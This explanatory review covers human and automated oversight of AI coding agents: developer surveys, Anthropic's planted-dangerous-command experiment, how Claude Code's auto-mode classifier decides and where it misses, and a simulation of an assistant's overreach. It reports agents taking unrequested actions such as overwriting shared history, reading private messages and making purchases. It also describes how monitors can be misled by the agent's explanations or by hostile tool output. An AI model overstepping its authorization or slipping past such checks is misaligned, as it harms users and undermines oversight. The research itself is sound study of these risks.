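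The companies also sell the products they are measuring, and their conclusions tend to support what they want to do. In February, Anthropic attributed the move away from prompts to growing trust, and advised against laws that would make people approve every action. In August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default, it said many users were probably approving prompts by reflex. These explanations are compatible, since the first concerns people who turned prompts off and the second concerns people who kept them, but each supported the company's case at the time. The counts are probably accurate, and a 97% approval rate reflects poorly on a product that had relied on users' approval for safety. Selective publication is a greater concern, because outsiders see only the figures a company decides to release.

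In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data through Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). A similar study of the Claude Code records could follow individual users and check whether, after the agent makes a serious mistake, they tighten their settings only for that kind of task. Calibrated users should do so, while people who are merely tired of prompts would probably return to their old setting within a few days.

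The change of default on August 14 is another test. Auto mode now spares users most prompts, so people who used bypass mode only to avoid interruptions should have little reason to go back to it. If a quarter of sessions still start in bypass mode, the users who start them either work in environments where mistakes are harmless or have stopped thinking about the setting.

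## Surveys of developers who supervise coding agents

Usage records show which settings people use, but not why they choose them or how closely they read what they approve. Surveys can cover both. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how much autonomy they gave their coding agents and how they checked the agents' work.

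The researchers recruited developers through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They received 583 submissions and discarded almost two thirds of them. The largest group of discarded responses, 251, came from the social media channel and were completed in less than 13 minutes, although the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. Another discarded response included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that an AI wrote it. The remaining developers had used agents for a median of 12 months, half used them daily, and 79% used Claude Code. The sample is not representative, but the main results pointed in the same direction in both recruitment channels.

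### Does autonomy depend on the developer or the task?

Respondents rated the autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The share who chose 4 or 5 was 53% for testing, 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. That order is sensible, but ratings for each activity covered the whole scale. Even for planning, 13% let the agent work independently.

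Wu and colleagues modeled each rating as the overall average plus three adjustments: one for how much autonomy that developer generally grants, one for how much that activity generally receives, and a remainder. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%.

The remainder accounts for the other 70.3% of the variation and could include a great deal of calibrated delegation. This result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that people apply one personal level of autonomy to everything, as most control-room operators did. Suppose Ana's tests are used to decide whether a medical device is safe, while hardly anyone reads her documentation. Ben's documentation has legal force, but his tests cover a hobby game. Ana rates testing 1 and documentation 5, and Ben does the opposite. Both developers average 3,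 and so do both activities, so all of the variation falls into the remainder even though both developers matched autonomy to the stakes. Ratings picked at random could have produced the same result.

Rast and Clayson (2026), in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, explain that in a design like this the remainder combines measurement error with how particular people respond to particular tasks. Separating them would require repeated ratings. If the same developers rated the same activities again a few weeks later, deliberate tailoring, unlike random error, should mostly reappear.

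The figures also imply that a developer's ratings for any two activities correlate at only about 0.28 (27.6 divided by 97.9). How much freedom a developer gives an agent in testing therefore only weakly predicts how much they give it in planning. Either these developers vary autonomy from task to task, or the scale is too noisy to show how consistent they are.

### The autonomy developers say they would accept

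In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied what 448 Microsoft developers would accept AI doing, rather than what they already allowed it to do. The developers wrote about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted 1,535 answers about particular tasks into five levels, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with the models' sorting.

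The median answer was the third level, at which AI does the work but a developer must approve it before it takes effect. Only 26% of developers went further, with 10% letting AI proceed unless they objected and 16% accepting full automation. The answers are probably older than the paper and date from July 2025. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) describes a survey of 860 Microsoft developers from that month, and Choudhuri and colleagues had the same number of responses before they removed people whose written answers lacked enough detail to use. Developers may accept more automation now that agents are much better.

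Compared with development work such as coding, the odds of accepting a higher level were 67% higher for testing, review and security, 58% lower for design and planning, and lowest for a category that included mentoring and communication. Task type, developers' feelings about each task, and their experience and attitudes together explained only 7% of the variation. Adding a separate baseline for each developer raised this to 49%. The 49% figure may overstate how consistent individual developers are, because the researchers often split one written response into several tasks, so a single general remark could produce several identical answers.

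The reasons behind these preferences only partly fit calibrated delegation. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, which fits if they feel more accountable where errors do more harm. Those who identified more with a task were less willing to let AI make decisions without their approval. Wanting to keep such work is a good reason to delegate less, but it is unrelated to the agent's reliability. Developers were also more willing to hand over decisions on demanding tasks. This could be reasonable too, because demanding work takes more effort to review, which makes an approval prompt less worthwhile.

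### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who supervise a coding agent have to check both the code it writes and the actions it takes. The code stays in the project, where they can compare it with the previous version. But a command can expose a password or delete a database without leaving a trace in the code, so developers have to predict its effects before it runs.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully. Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference is too uncertain to show that code review and action review are unrelated. If the true share among the other developers is 67%, the share among careful code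 reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, did report reviewing four types of action more closely, including destructive commands.

In the survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, which is a low threshold. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If developers' habits for each type were independent, at least 81% of them would have met the threshold (1 − 0.79⁷). Because fewer did, the same people must have tended to approve several types without looking closely, which suggests a general habit more than a judgment about each kind of action.

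The survey showed no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by reading the remaining requests more closely or by adding safeguards such as restricted access. Higher autonomy was correlated with less scrutiny in 48 of 77 comparisons, each pairing an activity with a type of action, and with more safeguards in none of 110. The 48 correlations were modest, from 0.16 to 0.43, and are not independent, because they come from the same people's answers. Even calibrated developers might not compensate, since someone with a reliable agent and a harmless project can reasonably grant more autonomy and apply less scrutiny.

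That defense is weaker for the 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed. They reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. Higher stakes should normally lead to more scrutiny, although their employers may protect the systems in other ways, such as by testing every change before release.

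Developers who knew of problems involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review. Of the 147 who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none (odds ratio 3.02).

Exposure could explain this, because people who use agents more hear of more incidents and face more prompts, which wear down their attention. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds ratio fell only to 2.76. But depending on their settings, one daily user may see five prompts a day and another several hundred, so the adjustment probably captures only part of their exposure. Careless approval can also cause incidents, and some respondents may have recognized a concerning practice as their own.

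The survey's best sign of calibration is that developers apparently want more control where they have seen an agent fail. Those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task were more likely to want it to stop and ask when instructions were ambiguous (66%, compared with 40% of the rest). Those who had stepped in because it used too much time or money were more likely to want it to ask when costs exceeded expectations (63%, compared with 20%). There was no such link for risky commands, perhaps because few developers have had one go badly wrong.

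### What goes into a permission decision

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is about individual permission prompts. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and used the interviews to write a survey, which 115 people completed. The table gives answers from the 107 who went on to the questions about permissions.

| Factor | Response | Share |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
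| Scope | More likely to allow access with clear limits | 81% |
| Scope | Less likely to allow a request that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Risk | More likely to allow read-only access | 98% |
| Risk | Less likely to allow file deletion | 69% |
| Risk | Would never grant full administrator rights | 56% |
| Familiarity | More likely to allow requests from a trusted tool or vendor | 57% |
| Familiarity | Check unexpected requests more carefully | 64% |
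| Environment | More likely to allow requests in an isolated environment | 82% |

These are mostly the right considerations. For instance, a request that doesn't fit the task may be overreach. The answers can be consistent with the tiny effect of activity in the other survey because the work is categorized differently in the two surveys. An agent can delete files during testing, documentation or almost any other activity, so a developer could be very careful about deletion and still give every activity the same rating.

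The effect of familiarity is harder to interpret. About 32% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which is what calibrated users should do. But 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which could reflect either calibration or habituation. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request. Time pressure also affects oversight. Another interviewee, with three hours left before a deadline, would let the agent generate everything, test whether it worked, and ship it without reading the code.

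### What developers say and what they do

People may describe their principles more accurately than their habits. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read requests carefully, so at least 22% said the first but not the second. Some of them may check only the file name or the command, which is sometimes enough. Still, Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt, and neither survey included observations of people answering prompts.

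An experiment helps show which self-reports to believe. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks and an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared the same person's ratings across tasks. When participants said they had been more thorough than usual, they had typically spent longer on the task and run the code more often. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. People who rated themselves as more thorough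 than other participants did not reliably check more.

This weakens the comparison between careful code reviewers and everyone else, because that comparison depends on respondents meaning the same thing by "carefully". If they don't, the survey could miss a real link between reviewing code and reviewing actions. Statements such as "I check deletions more carefully" are safer because they compare a person with themselves, but they can still mislead. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it labeled as AI-generated. Many said they reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly. They looked at it for longer, by up to 60% for complex code, but did not scan it in finer detail.

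*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) combined interviews with observed coding sessions, so it comes closer to showing how developers calibrate their trust. In the study, 15 professional engineers used AI assistants on tasks that affected security, and their trust was poorly matched to the sensitivity of the work. Whether they had learned to program before or after AI tools became common did not reliably predict how well they did.

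Session logs support one claim from the surveys, that developers actively supervise their agents. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 57% said they watched the agent and intervened when needed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 18,000 sessions that developers had agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 45.7%. However, most of this feedback came after the agent had acted, when it could still improve the code but couldn't prevent a harmful command.

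### What would make developers delegate more

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy, and coded 175 written answers. Of the respondents, 66% wanted more reliable agents, but 59% mentioned at least one of three other qualities: 35% wanted agents to be observable, so that users can see what they do and why; 34% wanted them bounded by permissions and other limits; and 19% wanted their actions to be reversible. One developer would allow an agent much more freedom as long as it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure".

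Each of these wishes corresponds to a term in the rule for when a prompt is worthwhile. A more reliable agent has a lower error rate, while limits and an undo function make each error less harmful. All three reduce the benefit of reviewing, so a calibrated user would respond by granting more autonomy. Observability, by contrast, can make a prompt more worthwhile by helping users catch a larger share of errors or review faster. It could still justify more autonomy if users can spot a problem while the agent works, or soon enough afterwards to undo it.

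Limits on access do not guarantee that an agent will stick to its task. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Of their survey respondents, 56% wanted finer control over permissions and 58% wanted lasting records of what the agent had done. Yet only 20% of the developers in the other survey kept or audited such records. Some may lack a convenient way to do so, but records also take time to read. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% sometimes skimped on or skipped reading the reasoning that agents already display, because of time, fatigue or too much information. A fuller log would help these respondents only if it made the few dangerous actions easy to find.

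## A planted dangerous command shown to 1,053 testers

In 2026, Anthropic measured how often developers would stop a dangerous action by planting a dangerous command among the prompts it showed to 1,053 paid testers. Surveys can't measure this, because people don't notice the dangerous actions they miss. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode.

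### What the testers approved

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts as they worked. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

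The testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
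| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to what auto mode's classifier caught. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

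Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If the 1,053 sessions shared only twenty, the 89% would be based on the classifier's handling of those twenty, making it much less certain than one would expect from the number of testers. The 110 commands that got past both reviewers might then be one or two commands repeated many times.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, then late in a session they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

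Habituation is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic could have ruled this out by planting the command at random points in sessions of equal length, but it doesn't say how it chose the moment. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar change among people reviewing agent-written code. Among reviewers who had dealt with more than one agent, the average approval rate rose over time by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for each of three agents. Such similar increases suggest that the reviewers became less critical, though the sample was small and all three agents may have improved.

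### What a 13.6% catch rate does to the value of a prompt

The earlier example for the cost rule assumed one harmful error in 200 actions, $400 per error and $0.50 per review. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, the testers' average, each prompt saves $0.27 on average, which is $0.23 less than the review costs. The saving is $0.34 at the testers' early rate of 17% and $0.10 at their rate of 5% after 50 prompts. To break even, prompts would need errors to cost about $735 each at the average rate and $2,000 each at the 5% rate.

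This assumes that each review takes thirty seconds, but people who approve by reflex are much faster. If a click takes three seconds, it costs $0.05, and a prompt with a 13.6% catch rate gains $0.22. In this example, careless approval is therefore better than no check but far worse than a classifier that catches 89% of errors at one cent per action, which gains $1.77. Adding a user prompt to the classifier would hardly help, because catching the extra 6 commands in 1,053 is worth about one cent per action, less than even a three-second click costs.

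The 13.6% is also an average over people who each saw one dangerous command. Perhaps every tester had a 13.6% chance of noticing it, or perhaps about one in seven read everything and the others read nothing. In the example, someone who catches every error gains $1.50 per prompt, which is still less than the gain from using the classifier, because careful reading takes time. For that person, manual approval becomes the better choice once an error costs more than about $890, but for a reviewer like the average tester it never does, however much an error costs.

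### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers had little reason to be careful. The project wasn't theirs and a ruined file wouldn't have affected them, so approving almost everything could count as good calibration. A developer with a real customer database might read the same prompt more carefully.

However, other features of the experiment should have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like a sensible next step.

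Higher stakes may not make people review much more carefully either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving more actions without close review than other respondents did. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands (62%) and about leaking secrets (68%), but those who were more concerned did not report more careful approval. These are self-reports, so the best check would be to repeat the experiment on people doing their own work. An employer could plant harmless decoys in its developers' sessions, as many companies do with fake phishing emails.

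The testers' level of skill is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Their experience matters because people can't refuse a command as dangerous if they don't know what it does.

The testers saw the dangerous command in a stream of harmless ones, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when they are prompted only if something looks wrong. When browsers displayed rare, full-page warnings about malware and phishing, at least 77% of users did not continue to the site. The low catch rate is therefore good evidence against asking users to approve every command, but weak evidence against approval prompts in general.

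### How automated review decides

Many of an agent's actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account, Claude Code first lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions covered by the user's narrower allow rules. It also lets through edits to files in the project folder, because users can inspect those afterwards with version control. The classifier receives the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

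The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased toward blocking. If it flags the material, the model examines it again and reasons before deciding, which clears most of the false alarms.

In both stages, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations to keep the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and it withholds the results because they may contain hostile instructions. The classifier has to judge whether the user authorized an action, not just whether the action would help with the task. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order.

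The first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases of overreach, and the classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The collection includes only cases that someone noticed, because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

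Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be unnecessary. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, the classifier would correctly block 83 of every 100,000 actions and wrongly block about 400. A false alarm usually does little harm, since the agent tries another way, but false alarms make the number of blocks a poor measure of harm prevented. Anthropic cites blocks in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but false alarms alone would produce at least one block in 15% of forty-action sessions.

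In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users have an advantage because they know what they meant. The planted-command experiment probably gave testers little chance to use this knowledge, since they could recognize a clearly dangerous command without it. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

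*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this weakness less than two weeks after its preview began. The researchers wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, extent or risk of the action vague. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions they judged unauthorized. One reason was that the classifier does not review edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and do not consider the two results contradictory. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules, so current rates may differ, but the 17% miss rate may not hold for users who give vague instructions.

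Some harm can't be seen by reading only the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes temporary files but can delete a project's source code if a file in the project defines it that way. In their tests, auto mode often let such commands through, though they ran it with other companies' models, so the exact rates may not apply to Anthropic's. A reviewing model did much better when it could see what the command had done in a reversible trial run, blocking the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and blocking only 1.0% of the harmless versions. Like the classifier, a person reading a permission prompt can't see this harm, and would have to open the other file to find it. People may therefore miss some errors because the prompt leaves out information, not because they aren't paying attention.

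### Flagged sessions from real work

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two ten-point scales, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

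These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic has not published how often it flagged sessions of each kind. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions ran longer, about six in 10,000 manual sessions and seven in 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Manual approval would then have a slightly lower rate of serious harm.

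Users also chose their own mode, and auto mode was still an optional preview. Anthropic had told them not to replace careful review with it on high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed this advice, manual sessions contained more of the work in which an error could damage a production database, so serious harm would be more common in those sessions even if both kinds of review were equally good.

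Many users had broad allow rules, so some commands ran without anyone approving them. Harm in a manual session therefore doesn't prove that someone approved it carelessly. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules so that the commands they cover go to the classifier. Part of its advantage may come from suspending rules that users had set themselves.

Counting problems per session probably makes auto mode look worse than counting them per action would, because auto mode sessions may contain more actions and so more chances for something to go wrong.

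The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show how much of the difference the classifier caused. Anthropic could have estimated this when it changed the default by switching a random group of users a few weeks early and comparing the harm in all their sessions with the harm in everyone else's.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Its figures indicate that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic commissioned the tester study and has released only a summary of the results. A favorable choice of commands could have inflated the classifier's 89% catch rate, but it would not explain why 910 people approved a clearly dangerous command.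 Willison, an independent developer, accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe. But he points out that the classifier let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to attacks.

### When most people keep the default

On August 14, 2026, a week after publishing these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22 it announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default on those plans. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions at organizations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, as do unattended runs.

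In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) describes choosing auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting responsibility for the consequences. Vonk sees the new default differently because it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Anthropic has not published how many people keep the new default. Even highly experienced users kept the old default, manual approval, in more than half of their sessions, so many people will probably keep auto mode too.

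Users can leave auto mode with a single keyboard shortcut, but the product encourages them to stay in it or switch to it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks many users with a different default once whether they want to change it to auto mode. Users in Manual mode who are tired of prompts can also switch to auto mode from within a prompt. Users whose sessions start in auto mode under the new default see a notice the first time.

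If the experiment's results hold in ordinary use, people who never change the setting are now safer than they were with manual approval. But their delegation is no better calibrated, because Anthropic chose the setting for them based on how an average user reviews commands, not on how carefully each person reads or how much harm an error would do them. Similarly, in the airport-security experiment, people would have done better with a good fixed aid than with the menu they chose from.

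Some users still change the setting to suit the task. Vorwerck describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks each comment himself when the agent reviews a colleague's work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns off auto mode when working on production systems and verifies each action himself. Kunsman weighs the time saved against how likely a mistake is and "how catastrophic that would be", which is close to the cost rule. Both choices fit calibrated delegation because they reserve human attention for the actions with the greatest consequences. But Anthropic selected these customers to promote the feature, so their examples can't show how common such behavior is. Garner Health, a health company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

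Leaving auto mode for important work can also increase risk, because the classifier no longer reviews the agent's commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is good advice for someone who will read every command and knows exactly what they authorized. But for someone who reads no better than the average tester, the chance of stopping a clearly dangerous command would fall from 89% to 13.6%.

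Users in auto mode can still set limits in the conversation. If they tell the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it, the classifier blocks attempts to publish until they lift the restriction. To permit something the classifier has blocked, they usually have to name the action and what makes it dangerous, since a general "go ahead" is not enough. But in a long session, Claude Code may condense the conversation and drop the message that set the limit, so Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

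## User-written rules compared with approving each action

People who are tired of prompts can instead write plain-language rules in advance, such as one that stops the agent from ever publishing anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people who wrote such rules let through more overreach, meaning actions beyond what they had asked for, than people who approved every action. Rules can still look like an attractive option because, as *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found, current agents often leave users to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect.

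### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, which pays people to try out products, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The 113 participants in the analysis each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day. The assistant sorted their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening.

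The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were needed for the user's request, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action with the amount, recipient or data involved, but were not told whether it went beyond the request.

The 34 people in the approval group allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. The 44 people in the escalation group decided only the ten that a model had escalated, which included all seven cases of overreach. The model had screened all 18 actions before the study and let the other eight run.

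The 35 people in the rule group first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", with no option selected in advance. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

| | Approval group | Escalation group | Rule group |
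| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the action and the order of presentation, Yan estimates that the rule group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. The approval group still allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so it didn't get its better result by refusing everything.

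All three groups caught a far higher share than Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. But more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were overreach, and nobody had to answer more than 18 prompts.

The rules did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving compared with the approval group was 12.9 seconds, with a confidence interval that ran from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan's totals imply that writing the rules took about 31 seconds, and users would do this only once. If later days followed the same pattern, the rule group would spend about 98 seconds a day on permissions and the approval group 142.

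However, the participants' rules accounted for less than a third of the reduction in prompts. The rule group saw 7.1 fewer prompts per person than the approval group, but five of those were for the routine actions that Yan had left outside the categories. The rules removed the prompt for only 2.1 of the other 13 actions per person.

### The $25 lounge pass

In the evening, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass that the user never asked for. Participants in the approval group saw a description of the purchase with "Allow" and "Deny" buttons. Eleven of the 34 (32%) allowed it.

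For the escalation group, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 compared the purchase with the user's task and concluded that the user should decide. These participants saw the same description and buttons, and 17 of the 44 (39%) allowed the purchase. Yan had told them that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, but they were no stricter than the approval group.

Participants in the rule group chose a rule for all spending before the day began. Thirty-one of the 35 chose "ask", so the assistant asked them about the lounge pass, and 19 of those 31 (61%) allowed it. Yan's counts imply that three of the other four chose "never" and one chose "allow". The assistant therefore bought the pass for 20 of the 35, or 57%.

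"Ask" was a reasonable rule for spending. It covered the ride to the airport, which the user had requested, and two extras the user had not requested, a pass and a $12 travel insurance policy. "Never" would have blocked the ride, and under "allow" the agent would have bought both extras. People who chose "ask" could have approved only the ride, but most approved each extra.

### How the overreach got through

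The same thing happened across the whole day. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in the rule group. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 prompted participants for approval. Participants approved 133 of these, or 90% of the overreach that went through.

If the rule group had approved overreach prompts at the approval group's rate of 40%, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as the approval group. So the rules themselves did not, on balance, let more overreach through. The gap came from how people answered the prompts, and the rule group was more lenient on all seven actions.

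| Share of prompts approved | Approval group | Escalation group | Rule group |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
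| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

These percentages are not fully comparable, because people in the rule group saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". Someone who chose "never" for private data would probably have refused to let the assistant read their messages, and that refusal is missing from the last column. Missing refusals can't explain the whole gap, though. If the rule group had refused all 46 overreach actions that their rules settled, it would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in the approval group.

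Yan's experiment can't show why the rule group was more lenient. Haste seems unlikely, since the rule group spent about nine seconds on each prompt and the approval group about eight, although the approval group also had more trivial requests. People who have written a rule may feel that they have already dealt with the risk. They may also take a prompt as a sign that the assistant is obeying them, and so find the action itself less suspicious. Researchers could test both ideas by giving some participants ready-made "ask" rules and comparing their approvals with those of people who wrote the same rules.

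In the escalation group, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, but participants then approved 46% of them, so the overreach that went ahead was due to people's decisions more than the model's detection. A design that blocked whatever the model flagged, as Claude Code's auto mode does, would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

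### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

Yan describes the frequent choice of "ask" as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. Before the simulated day, participants answered eight questions, two for each category of action, about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. For example, they said whether it should pay a small, necessary fee on its own, and whether it should buy an optional pass they hadn't asked for.

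The rule group's answers suggest that most people wrote "ask" for understandable reasons. In 66 of the 140 cases, the person had answered a category's two questions differently, and in 53 of those they wrote an "ask" rule. A single rule cannot, for example, let the assistant pay fees but forbid it from buying extras. In another 52 cases, the person had wanted to be asked both times, and all but one wrote "ask".

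People answered "automatically" twice or "never" twice in only 22 cases. Eleven of these became the matching rule and, by subtraction, ten became "ask". So some people were reluctant to commit, but that accounts for only about one in eleven of the "ask" rules.

A larger gap appeared when people answered the prompts. The rule group received 56 overreach prompts for actions like those they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 (43%), and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one. Their earlier answers were still somewhat predictive, since they approved 67% of overreach prompts overall. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found a similar mismatch. Participants ranked urgency as the most important reason to want an AI draft, but their choices depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take.

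Some "never" rules blocked actions the user needed. The six for spending, sending and deleting blocked 11 overreach actions but also 11 necessary ones. The ten for private data blocked 20 overreach actions and nothing the user needed, because both private-data actions that day were overreach. If everyone had chosen "never" for private data, the rule group would have blocked 54% of overreach. But they couldn't have known this in advance, and an assistant that can never open private messages would be useless for many ordinary jobs.

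People may commit more readily to narrower rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people whether an assistant could share particular data with particular services. Participants answered "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7% of the time, so 44.5% of their answers were permanent, compared with 18.6% of Yan's rules. They also chose "always" less often when the stakes were higher, for 22.2% of requests about finance compared with 55.6% of those about entertainment.

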